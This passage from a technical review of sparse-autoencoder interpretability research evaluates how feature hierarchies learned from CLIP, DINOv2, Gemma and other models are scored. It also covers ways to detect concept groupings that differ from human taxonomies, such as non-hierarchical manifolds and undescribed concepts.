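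$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(y)\,\cos(e(x), e(y))}{\sum_{x,y} \tilde a_f(x)\,\tilde a_f(y)}.$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly.

Abstractness compares a parent $p$ with its child $c$. The link passes if $s_m(p) < s_m(c)$, because pictures of animals should vary more than pictures of birds. The graph's score is the share of links that pass.

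Sibling similarity measures whether a parent's children belong together. For each child, take the 20 images that activate it most strongly and average their embeddings, weighted by activation, to get $\bar e_c$. The score is the average cosine between these vectors over all pairs of the parent's $n$ children:

$$s_{ss}(p) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\bar e_i, \bar e_j).$$

The other four scores use only the activations:

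$$\begin{aligned}
\text{activation implication:}\quad & s_{ai}(p,c) = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)\\
\text{activation dominance:}\quad & s_{ad}(p,c) = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)\\
\text{refinement frequency:}\quad & s_{rf}(p) = P(\text{at least one child fires} \mid a_p > 0)\\
\text{conditional correlation:}\quad & s_{cc}(p) = \rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation over the inputs on which at least one child fires.

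Suppose an animal feature fires on four photographs with strengths 6, 5, 3 and 2, and its only child, a bird feature, fires on the same photographs with strengths 1, 2, 4 and 5. Activation implication is 1, so there is no absorption in the usual sense. But dominance is only 2/4, and the conditional correlation is −1 because the animal feature weakens as the bird feature strengthens. Grandien and colleagues wanted to detect this soft absorption.

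They don't expect a good hierarchy to score perfectly. If an egg feature sits below a chicken feature, the model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that a chicken laid it. A parent feature can also fire on a case that none of its children cover, which lowers refinement frequency.

None of the formulas refers to a human category. One of the CLIP hierarchies includes angels among its birds, and this does not lower its score if CLIP's embeddings place the two close together.

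### The check on ImageNet

Grandien and colleagues applied the first three scores to the ImageNet-1k class hierarchy to test whether the scores can be used to recognise a sensible hierarchy. They sampled up to 1,000 photographs per class and used class membership in place of a feature's activation. Average monosemanticity was 0.69, 94% of links passed the abstractness test, and sibling similarity was 0.86.

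The activation scores would have been uninformative here. A photograph of a beagle belongs equally to *dog* and *animal*, so implication, dominance and refinement frequency would be perfect by construction, and the correlation would be undefined. The check therefore doesn't help evaluate the four scores that deal with absorption.

For the other three, it shows only that a hierarchy people consider good gets good scores. A bad hierarchy could also score well, and on abstractness it probably would. Suppose we pool equal numbers of photographs of birds, chairs and trucks and call the result a category. If the average similarity is 0.7 within a class and 0.5 between classes, the pool's monosemanticity is about $(0.7 + 2 \times 0.5)/3 = 0.57$. That is below 0.7, so all three links pass. Grandien and colleagues use 0.5 as the chance level for abstractness, but for nested categories the chance level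 is probably close to 1.

Sibling similarity could rule out this made-up category, but 0.86 is hard to interpret without the figure for random groups of ImageNet classes. Random pairs of features average about 0.6 in most of Grandien and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries, but 0.85 in one of them.

The check also can't show that an unfamiliar hierarchy with low scores is unsound, because it again uses a human taxonomy as the standard. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty with ordinary taxonomies. One of its scores measures how well similarity in meaning correlates with closeness in the taxonomy, and the other uses a natural language inference model to check each parent-child link. The paper validates both scores by showing that they correlate well with F1 against ground-truth taxonomies. A validation that didn't favour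 human categories would need artificial data with a known hierarchy that people wouldn't have come up with.

### Six kinds of dictionary

Grandien and colleagues used the scores to compare six kinds of dictionary, each with about 6,100 features. They trained them on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and on the vectors for image patches inside Google's multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B. One was an ordinary Top-K SAE. The others were:

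- ArchMSAE, a Matryoshka SAE in which nested groups of features each have to reconstruct the input
- ActMSAE, which instead has to reconstruct the input from its 64 most active features, then from its 128 most active, and so on
- EWG-SAE, which penalises activity more heavily in some groups of features than in others
- MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over
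- H-SAE, the gated design of Muchane and colleagues

Only H-SAE comes with explicit links between features. For the rest, Grandien and colleagues linked a parent feature to a child if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was active. They then removed very small hierarchies and any parent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. The table gives the number of features in each graph, with the number below the second level in brackets, averaged over three training runs.

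| Dictionary | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 (80) | 833 (102) | 854 (28) |
| EWG-SAE | 974 (3) | 465 (1) | 1,096 (6) |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 (2) | 428 (0) | 639 (14) |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 (1,147) | 1,976 (315) | 2,905 (588) |
| MP-SAE | no graph | no graph | 245 (0) |
| H-SAE | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) | 6,137 (0) |

Most of the graphs have few features below the second level. Grandien and colleagues call ActMSAE the exception, which is clearly right for CLIP. On DINOv2 the difference is smaller, with 16% of ActMSAE's linked features below the second level, compared with 12% of the ordinary Top-K SAE's.

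Some of ActMSAE's depth may also come from near-duplicates. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its features, or half of those in the graph, have a sibling that fires with them on more than half of the inputs where either fires. Most of these are at the lower levels, where parents and children also differ only slightly in abstractness. None of the seven scores penalises duplicates, and duplicates raise the sibling similarity score. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap separately, and anyone using their scores should do the same.

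The ordinary Top-K SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its features can form a sensible hierarchy even though it isn't trained to produce one. But the activation strengths of its parent and child features were largely inconsistent. Soft absorption appeared in every kind of dictionary that produced a graph. The average conditional correlation was above zero in each, but in a substantial number of families the parent weakened as its children strengthened. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suspect that the sparsity constraint itself is the cause, and suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

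Activation implication is not very informative in this comparison, since the 90% rule guarantees a high value. To test how much the rule mattered, the paper also built graphs from a measure of how similarly two features' strengths vary. The main trends held. MP-SAE now had a graph on CLIP, with about 500 features, but only 3% of its links passed the abstractness test. Its sibling similarity was 0.80 and its activation dominance was 0.94, so reporting only those two scores would make a meaningless hierarchy look good.

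### Why H-SAE did badly on images and well on text

H-SAE's gates gave it nearly perfect activation implication, but its abstractness was close to zero, so by this measure almost every child was more general than its parent. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to children that don't represent anything coherent. For example, one parent responded to pictures of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the top images for one child had nothing recognisable in common.

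The hierarchy is therefore not upside down. The abstractness test treats low monosemanticity as a sign of generality, so it can't distinguish a general feature from a meaningless one. This can also raise the score, because a meaningless parent, such as the feature that Cao and colleagues found firing on 20% of tokens, would pass the test with almost any coherent child. Incoherent features also explain H-SAE's unusual score of 0.85 for random pairs on CLIP. If a feature's top images are unrelated, their average will be close to the average of all images, so any two such features look alike.

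Muchane and colleagues had reported much better results on text. They trained H-SAE on a billion token vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAE reconstructed the vectors better than an ordinary Top-K SAE with the same number of top-level features, and it had less absorption on a first-letter test and fewer duplicate features for different languages. The eight strongest features at the end of an English passage differed from those for its French translation by 8.4 features on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no overlap).

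None of these tests measures whether the children are special cases of their parents. Muchane and colleagues rely on examples for that, such as a marriage feature above divorce and engagement, or an airport feature above US airports. They published visualisations of hundreds of features, but no score for how often the children are coherent. The same dictionary could in principle produce both the good results on text and the poor ones on images.

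The settings also differ in ways that should affect the results. Grandien and colleagues' H-SAE had 361 parents, while the largest in the text study had about 16,000. Both activate 32 parents at a time, so the average parent is active on about 9% of images in the first study and 0.2% of tokens in the second. A parent active on 9% of images has to be very broad, and it has only 16 children to divide those images among. A whole-image embedding also mixes everything in the picture, which might make coherent children harder to learn, but the results were similar on Gemma-4's image patches. Running the abstractness test on an H-SAE trained on text would show how much of the failure is due to images.

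### Links that co-firing gets wrong

Cao and colleagues object to inferring links from co-firing alone. This method placed a party-politics feature below their time feature. Raising the 90% threshold would not remove the link, because the time feature was active every time the party-politics feature was.

They add a reconstruction condition. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of the parent and child, and let $d_c^*$ be the direction in the model's activations that represents what the child responds to. They estimate $d_c^*$ by training a linear classifier to pick out the tokens on which the child fires. The score is

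$$S_{res}(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big).$$

The score is high only if both features help rebuild the child's concept. The time feature scores well with two children that fire on narrower time expressions and poorly with the politics feature. The meaningless feature that fires on 20% of tokens correlates weakly with the directions of all ten children that Cao and colleagues tested.

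The reconstruction condition isn't enough alone either. One feature fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as number prefixes, and its direction is slightly closer to the Monday direction than the time feature's is. If we used direction alone, we would classify "Monday" as a kind of number prefix. So we also require that the parent fires when the child does.

The paper's own dictionary, Tree SAE, gates each child feature on its parent and moves inactive children to other parents during training. The main test, on GPT-2 small, sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. A link counted as genuine if the parent's and child's directions were both among the five in the dictionary most correlated with the child's classifier. Tree SAE had a much larger share of genuine links than Top-K, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs. Its built-in links also did slightly better than links inferred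 from co-firing in the same dictionary.

This advantage comes partly from training. Cao and colleagues show, in a simplified setting with one parent and one child, that Tree SAE's loss pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. Tree SAE is therefore trained to meet the condition they score it on, although some of its links still violate that condition. The result for ordinary Top-K SAEs is better evidence that the condition is reasonable, because links with higher activation coverage satisfied it more often even though nothing in the training favours it.

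The condition suits unfamiliar hierarchies well because the classifier learns from the child's own firings. Nobody has to name the child or recognise what it has in common with the parent.

### A trained feature forest

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four dictionaries together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features. Each feature's parent is the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary, except that the 20% with the weakest matches have no parent. The result is a forest of separate trees. During training, a loss penalises the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's:

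$$\Big\|f_p(x) - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

Training also occasionally replaces a parent with its children when reconstructing the input. Luo and colleagues call the method HSAE, but it is a different method from the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues. It has no gates, so a child can fire without its parent.

They compare the forest with one built afterwards from four separately trained dictionaries, using activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

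| Score | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent fires when the child does | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Probability that the child fires when the parent does | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Hamming distance (lower is better) | 21.3 | 36.1 |

For the last row, they predict that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and count how often the prediction is wrong. This count, the distance, is hard to compare across dictionaries because it grows with the number of active features. When Luo and colleagues doubled the number of active features from 50 to 100, the distance rose from 21.3 to 46.3, although the probability in the first row fell only to 0.747.

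All three scores improve when parents and children fire together, which the loss trains them to do. Without this loss, the distance rises to 29.7. The results show that the loss works, but not that the links are meaningful. The method also did much worse on Qwen3-4B, where parents fired only 35% of the times their children did, compared with 31% for separately trained dictionaries. Even in Gemma, the average link falls well short of Grandien and colleagues' 90% rule.

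To test whether linked features were related in meaning, Luo and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-Max text that activated each feature in 5,000 parent-child pairs. It identified a parent-child relationship more often in the forest than in the baseline. But they asked only whether either feature was a more specific version of the other, so a reversed link would also count as correct. The test also still depends on human categories, because Qwen3-Max was trained on human text and might reject a sound link that has no familiar description.

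### Where human similarity comes back in

Scores based on embeddings have a milder version of this problem. The monosemanticity score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which computed it from DINOv2 similarities and checked it against human judgements. People saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single thing. They agreed with the score on 79.0% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but 55.7% when they were less than 0.1 apart. The abstractness test counts any difference, however small, so a link can pass on a difference that people would barely notice.

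The score in that study was meant to match human perception. Someone looking for a model's own hierarchy may not want this, and each model's own embeddings, which Grandien and colleagues use, are the better choice for them. Human language still influences CLIP's embeddings, because CLIP learned from captions, and its "pool" grouping probably reflects that. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so captions can't explain a grouping's high score in its embeddings.

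Monosemanticity scores also depend on the embedding model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between CLIP embeddings of different images, against 0.07 for DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Scores are therefore higher with CLIP even if the features are no more coherent, so raw scores from different models are not comparable.

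They propose a score that needs no embeddings. Let $B_x$ be the set of features that fire on image $x$ more strongly than their training average. For each pair of images that activate the feature in question, the score takes the overlap

$$\frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x \cup B_y|}$$

and averages it over the pairs. In 16 of 18 dictionaries trained on DINOv3, its rank correlation with the embedding-based score was above 0.75. One could use it in the abstractness test instead of $s_m$, which would remove the outside standard of similarity. The drawback is that the measure then depends on the dictionary under test. If a dictionary splits *bird* into dozens of narrow features, two photographs of birds will have few features in common, and a perfectly good bird feature will look incoherent.

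## What a non-human hierarchy would look like and how to detect it

A hierarchy that no person would have drawn could still score well on internal consistency, but its scores wouldn't show how it differs from a human one. It could differ in at least four ways. A model might sort familiar things by an unfamiliar principle, place things under several parents, form groups that have no common name, or organise things in a structure that isn't a hierarchy.

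### Familiar things on another principle

Two of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues recovered from CLIP contain only familiar things. In one, a feature for birds sits above features for various kinds of bird, including one for chickens that sits above roosters, hens and eggs. Angels are also under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. In the other, the "pool" hierarchy, billiards sits beside swimming pools and fishing ponds and divides into two narrower features.

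The two groupings seem to follow different principles. Angels in pictures look a bit like birds, but a billiards table looks nothing like a swimming pool and shares only the English word "pool" with it.

Placing eggs under chickens is less exotic. Grandien and colleagues count any more specific aspect of a concept as its child, so a tennis racket can sit under tennis. Neither link would fit WordNet's noun hierarchy, because an egg isn't a kind of chicken and a racket isn't a kind of tennis. This difference probably explains many disagreements with WordNet, so it helps to check which relation a link expresses before calling it alien.

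### Several parents

WordNet's noun meanings have an average of 1.03 parents each, by Nava and Wyart's counts, and features in feature hierarchies have more. In the deepest hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues built for CLIP, 2,970 features have at least one parent, with 6,170 parent links in total, or about 2.1 parents each. The figure for an ordinary Top-K dictionary is about 1.5.

Some of these extra parents are probably near-duplicates and should be merged before counting. The rest may make sense to people, like the weasel's links to small mammals and predators, or "tw" under both t and w. Of the four departures, this one is the weakest evidence on whether a model thinks differently from people, because human categories overlap too.

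### Groups with no ready name

Zhang and colleagues found some groups of this kind in Gemma by intersecting features. They took 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and had a language model write a rule for the tokens on which both fire. Hardly any of these intersections matched an existing feature. For 37 of the 120 pairs (31%), the rule had an F1 above 0.7.

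The language model also classified how each of the 37 intersections related to the two original features. In 14 cases, the intersection was their obvious shared meaning. For example, one feature fires on names from the ancient world, such as Mesopotamia and Pompeii, another fires on words such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both fire on "fossil" and "antiquity". In 16 cases, the intersection captured only part of what the features shared. In the other 7, the model found nothing in common between the two features, yet their intersection was a clean concept. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of arranging and sorting both fire on verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, and the rule for these verbs had an F1 of 0.94.

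English has no everyday word for the group that includes adding and sorting, though a programmer might call them edit operations. But the group isn't very strange, since a person might well have noticed that both are things one does to a list. Another of the 7 groups consists of chemical elements, metals and minerals. The count of 7 therefore measures how often the judge was surprised, which is a weak guide to how many of the concepts would be new to people.

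Most intersections (the other 83) had no rule that fitted well, and 6 of those had no describable pattern at all, even where the two features fired together 18 times as often as chance. Rules for the tokens on which only one of the two features fires did even worse, no better than chance, so those tokens are a poor place to look for new concepts.

### Structure that is not a hierarchy

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. If the seven day features were placed under a feature for days, they would look like an ordinary branch of a taxonomy, and the loop would not be visible. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show several such curved shapes, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface that encodes hue and lightness, and temperatures and years also vary smoothly.

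A tree can't represent a loop without cutting it. If Monday and Tuesday form one branch and Wednesday and Thursday another, Tuesday is as far from Wednesday in the tree as Monday is from Thursday. The lost information affects the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

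An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a few features that fire together everywhere on it and vary in strength, like coordinates. Alternatively, each feature could fire on only one stretch, and together they would cover the manifold like tiles. In tests on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the compact solution worked best when about four features were active at a time. In Llama, five types of dictionary produced a mixture of the two solutions. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions, and some were redundant.

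Most dictionaries had some year features that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. A year such as 1987 could therefore activate both a feature for years ending in 7 and a feature for the 1980s, and neither of these categories contains the other.

To find such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to the pattern of which features fire:

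$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Features with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for a group. In one Llama dictionary, this method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how imprecise or uncertain a scientific measurement is.

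However, strong couplings don't show the shape of a group. Bird and fish features also exclude each other, and they belong in a tree. Features in a loop should have an order, so that a Tuesday feature sometimes fires weakly on Monday and Wednesday but not on Friday. Ordinary siblings need not overlap this way. Another way to see the shape is to project the activations onto the group's decoder directions, which was the most faithful of the views that Bhalla and colleagues compared.

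Clustering the decoder directions would probably miss these groups. In a small comparison with three features each for days, colours and temperature, the similarity of decoder directions didn't separate the three groups. Ising couplings separated them, as did simple counts of how often one feature fires when another does.

### A test that starts from the features

These examples don't show how much of a dictionary's structure is a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by starting from the features, whereas their mapping of spelling concepts started from human labels. They put 269,580 features from their 36 Gemma dictionaries into one lattice, leaving out features that fire very rarely or on a very large share of tokens. For each child feature, they identified an upper feature, which is the smallest feature that contains at least 70% of the child's tokens.

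They then had a language model write one rule for the child and one for the upper feature, and tested both on held-out tokens. A pair passed if the upper feature behaved like a hypernym, meaning that its rule accepted the child's tokens and the child's rule rejected the upper feature's other tokens.

| Share of all tokens on which the upper feature fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed | Child's tokens accepted by the upper rule | Upper feature's other tokens accepted by the upper rule |
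|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% | 81% | 35% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% | 54% | 31% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% | 23% | 17% |

When a random feature of the same size replaced the upper feature, no pair passed in any row. Size therefore doesn't explain the 70%, and there does seem to be a hierarchy that nobody supplied. But 87% of child features have an upper feature in the bottom row, so even if all the others belonged in the top row, only about 12% of the links would pass.

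The last column is also a reason for caution about the 70%. A rule for news media should fit the whole news-media feature about equally well, but in the top row the general rule accepts 81% of the child's tokens and only 35% of the upper feature's other tokens. Some of these upper features may be mixtures in which the child is the clearest part.

The test does not rely on a human taxonomy, so it can find hierarchies that people never thought to draw. However, a pair of features can pass only if a language model can describe both in human language.

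### A detection procedure

Suppose a recovered hierarchy contains a link that the reference taxonomy lacks. To find out whether the link reflects a different organisation in the model, a researcher could:

1. list the disagreements that survive small changes to the matching rule and thresholds
2. rule out noise and artefacts of the dictionary
3. repeat the analysis with other random seeds, dictionary types and models
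4. try rival taxonomies, based for example on word form, appearance or topic
5. write a rule for the group and test whether it predicts firing on held-out inputs
6. intervene on the model and check whether its output changes as the rule implies.

The "pool" feature shows how this would work. Grandien and colleagues present it as an example and haven't run these checks on it.

**Stable disagreements.** Many human taxonomies could group swimming pools with fishing ponds, since both hold water, but the link to billiards needs explaining. To count as stable, the billiards link should remain when the co-firing threshold rises from 90% to 95% and when only fairly strong activations count as firing.

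**Noise and artefacts.** Grandien and colleagues show two hierarchies from the same kind of dictionary that would fail here. In the first, the parent feature is automatically labelled "asheville" but responds mainly to birds in flight against an open sky. Its children, which include features for moon imagery and plants, are largely unrelated to it and to each other. In the second, the parent is labelled "moroccan" and most of its children are noisy, including one that fires on placeholder graphics.

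The pool feature looks more coherent, but a dictionary could still have combined two unrelated concepts into one feature. One can check by comparing CLIP's own vectors directly. If the two concepts are related in CLIP, the vectors for photographs of billiards tables should be more similar to those for swimming pools than the vectors for, for example, table-tennis tables are.

Grandien and colleagues trained each dictionary three times and got hierarchies with nearly the same number of features, but the links between those features could still differ. To test this directly, one could take the photographs that activate the pool feature in one run and check whether the other runs have a feature that covers both the water and the billiards tables.

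A link between features may still be real even if it doesn't reappear in another training run. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can tile the same manifold in many equally good ways, so individual features may differ between runs while the manifold's shape stays the same. For concepts such as weekdays or colours, comparing whole groups of features makes more sense.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studies context rather than hierarchy, but its design is useful for testing whether a hierarchy repeats across models. The researchers measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted between a neutral prompt and prompts that draw attention to, for example, a word's category or its sensory properties. To predict a held-out word's shift in one model, they averaged the shifts of other words in that model, giving the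 most weight to words that had shifted similarly to the held-out word in a different model. These predictions were significantly better than the baseline. A researcher could likewise use the groups in one model to predict which held-out items another model groups together.

Success would show that a group isn't an accident of one dictionary, but not that it reflects more than word statistics, which models trained on similar text share. Hu and colleagues also found that each word shifts in its own direction, so a group that appears in one kind of prompt may disappear in another. Analyses of text are therefore worth repeating in several contexts.

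**Rival taxonomies.** At least three principles could put billiards with swimming pools, and they predict different members:

| Principle | Should also be in the group | Should be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Word form (captions contain "pool") | Tide pools, car pools | Snooker tables, if their captions say "snooker" |
| Appearance (a flat, evenly coloured surface) | Tennis courts, lawns | Car pools |
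| Topic (leisure and hotels) | Bowling alleys, hot tubs | Tide pools |

A researcher would label photographs in all three ways and test which labelling best fits the feature on held-out data. They would also need to run the same search on random groups of the same size as a baseline.

Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping of billiards with swimming pools to CLIP's captions. If they are right, a model trained only on images should not put the two under the same parent, though it might still group pools with ponds. They trained dictionaries on such a model, DINOv2, but don't report checking whether it groups billiards with pools.

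Finding no link between billiards and swimming pools in DINOv2 would suggest that the link comes from the word "pool" only if DINOv2 has good features for both and keeps groupings that depend on appearance. These checks are needed because its hierarchies are smaller in general. Angels under birds would be a natural control for the second check. Captions in another language could provide a further test, since French uses *piscine* for the swimming pool and *billard* for the game.

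The written rule for the pool feature might be "an English caption for this photograph would probably contain the word 'pool'". The held-out photographs should include difficult cases, such as snooker tables and ponds that people would call lakes, in realistic proportions, so that a rule that is too broad scores worse.

CLIP compares pictures with captions, so one can remove the pool feature's contribution from the vector for a billiards photograph and measure how its similarity to different captions changes. If the word "pool" holds the group together, the photograph should become less similar to "a pool table" and stay about as similar to "a billiards table". If appearance or topic holds it together, both similarities should fall. Removing another feature that is equally active on the photograph would show how much change to expect from any edit of that size.

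An intervention on a manifold has to follow the manifold's shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing a single feature pushes the activation off the manifold, which may be why steering with individual features so often works badly.

### When nobody can state the rule

The hard case is a group that passes the checks for noise and repetition, but no person or language model can write a working rule for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think we should expect such cases because people and machines divide up the world differently. They cite move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because of a general pattern that people still haven't identified.

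Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving a machine's concept a new word. For example, researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of reviews and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write its concept as sentiment$_M$, to show that it only overlaps with what people mean by sentiment. The same notation would help with feature hierarchies, because readers assume that a feature labelled "birds" matches WordNet's *bird*. The label birds$_M$ leaves open whether the feature also includes angels.

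They consider the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts, and reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another objection is that existing words are enough, since one can always write a longer description. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but answer that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. This concession matters here because, if every real group has some description, however long, then failing to state a group's rule only means that nobody has found it yet.

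People can also learn a concept without a description. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its activations for directions that might represent concepts, and kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept better from example positions than from random ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a novelty check then removed 27.1% of the rest.

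Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. Their scores on new puzzles rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. With only four players, chance and practice could explain part of the improvement, but the study is the best evidence so far that people can learn a machine's concept from examples. Schut and colleagues also strengthened concept directions inside AlphaZero to test whether they affected its play.

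A description of a concept can also work even though people would reject it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector, using answers that show a particular property. For seven simple properties, such as flattery or brevity, using the new word in a prompt closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's full description, which closed 83% of the gap.

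One of the synonyms that Gemma gave for the word meaning "single-sentence" was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. A person checking descriptions for plausibility would have rejected this one because it looks like a mistake. A plausible description can also work poorly. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the word itself closed the whole gap, but Gemma's description of it closed only 32%.

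In these experiments the researchers chose known properties. To use the method on an unexplained group of features, one could train a new word on texts that activate the group, ask the model for more such texts, and count how often the group fires on them. A word trained on a random set of texts would be the control.

Sceptics, however, worry that a group nobody can describe is usually noise, and that calling it an alien concept gives researchers an excuse to keep it. The evidence mostly supports them. Very few of AlphaZero's candidate directions were teachable, and some of Gemma's intersections had no pattern even though their features often fired together. Failing to find human concepts also doesn't show that other concepts have replaced them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human chess concepts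 could be read from the early layers of a grandmaster-level model with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but accuracy could also drop if the human concepts were still there in a form that is harder to read.

A single feature can look meaningless because it covers only part of a larger shape, so researchers should look for the features that cover the rest before they discard it.

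Recurrence across training runs isn't enough to separate noise from an undescribed concept. A feature for placeholder graphics would probably recur in every run because the graphics are in the data. A stronger test is whether people or a separate network can learn the group from examples. They are shown half of the group's inputs and then try to pick out the other half from a mix that includes close non-members. If the group is an arbitrary subset of its parent, they should do no better than chance. If they succeed, the group has a pattern that extends to new cases, even if nobody can put it into words. An intervention can then show whether the model uses that pattern, provided its effect on new inputs is consistent and differs from the effect of a random change of the same size.

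A failure to learn is harder to interpret, because the learner may lack the background the concept requires. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's positions because they already knew a lot about chess, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from them. Before dismissing a group as noise, one should therefore try teaching it to an expert in the subject and to a network at least as capable as the one that produced it.
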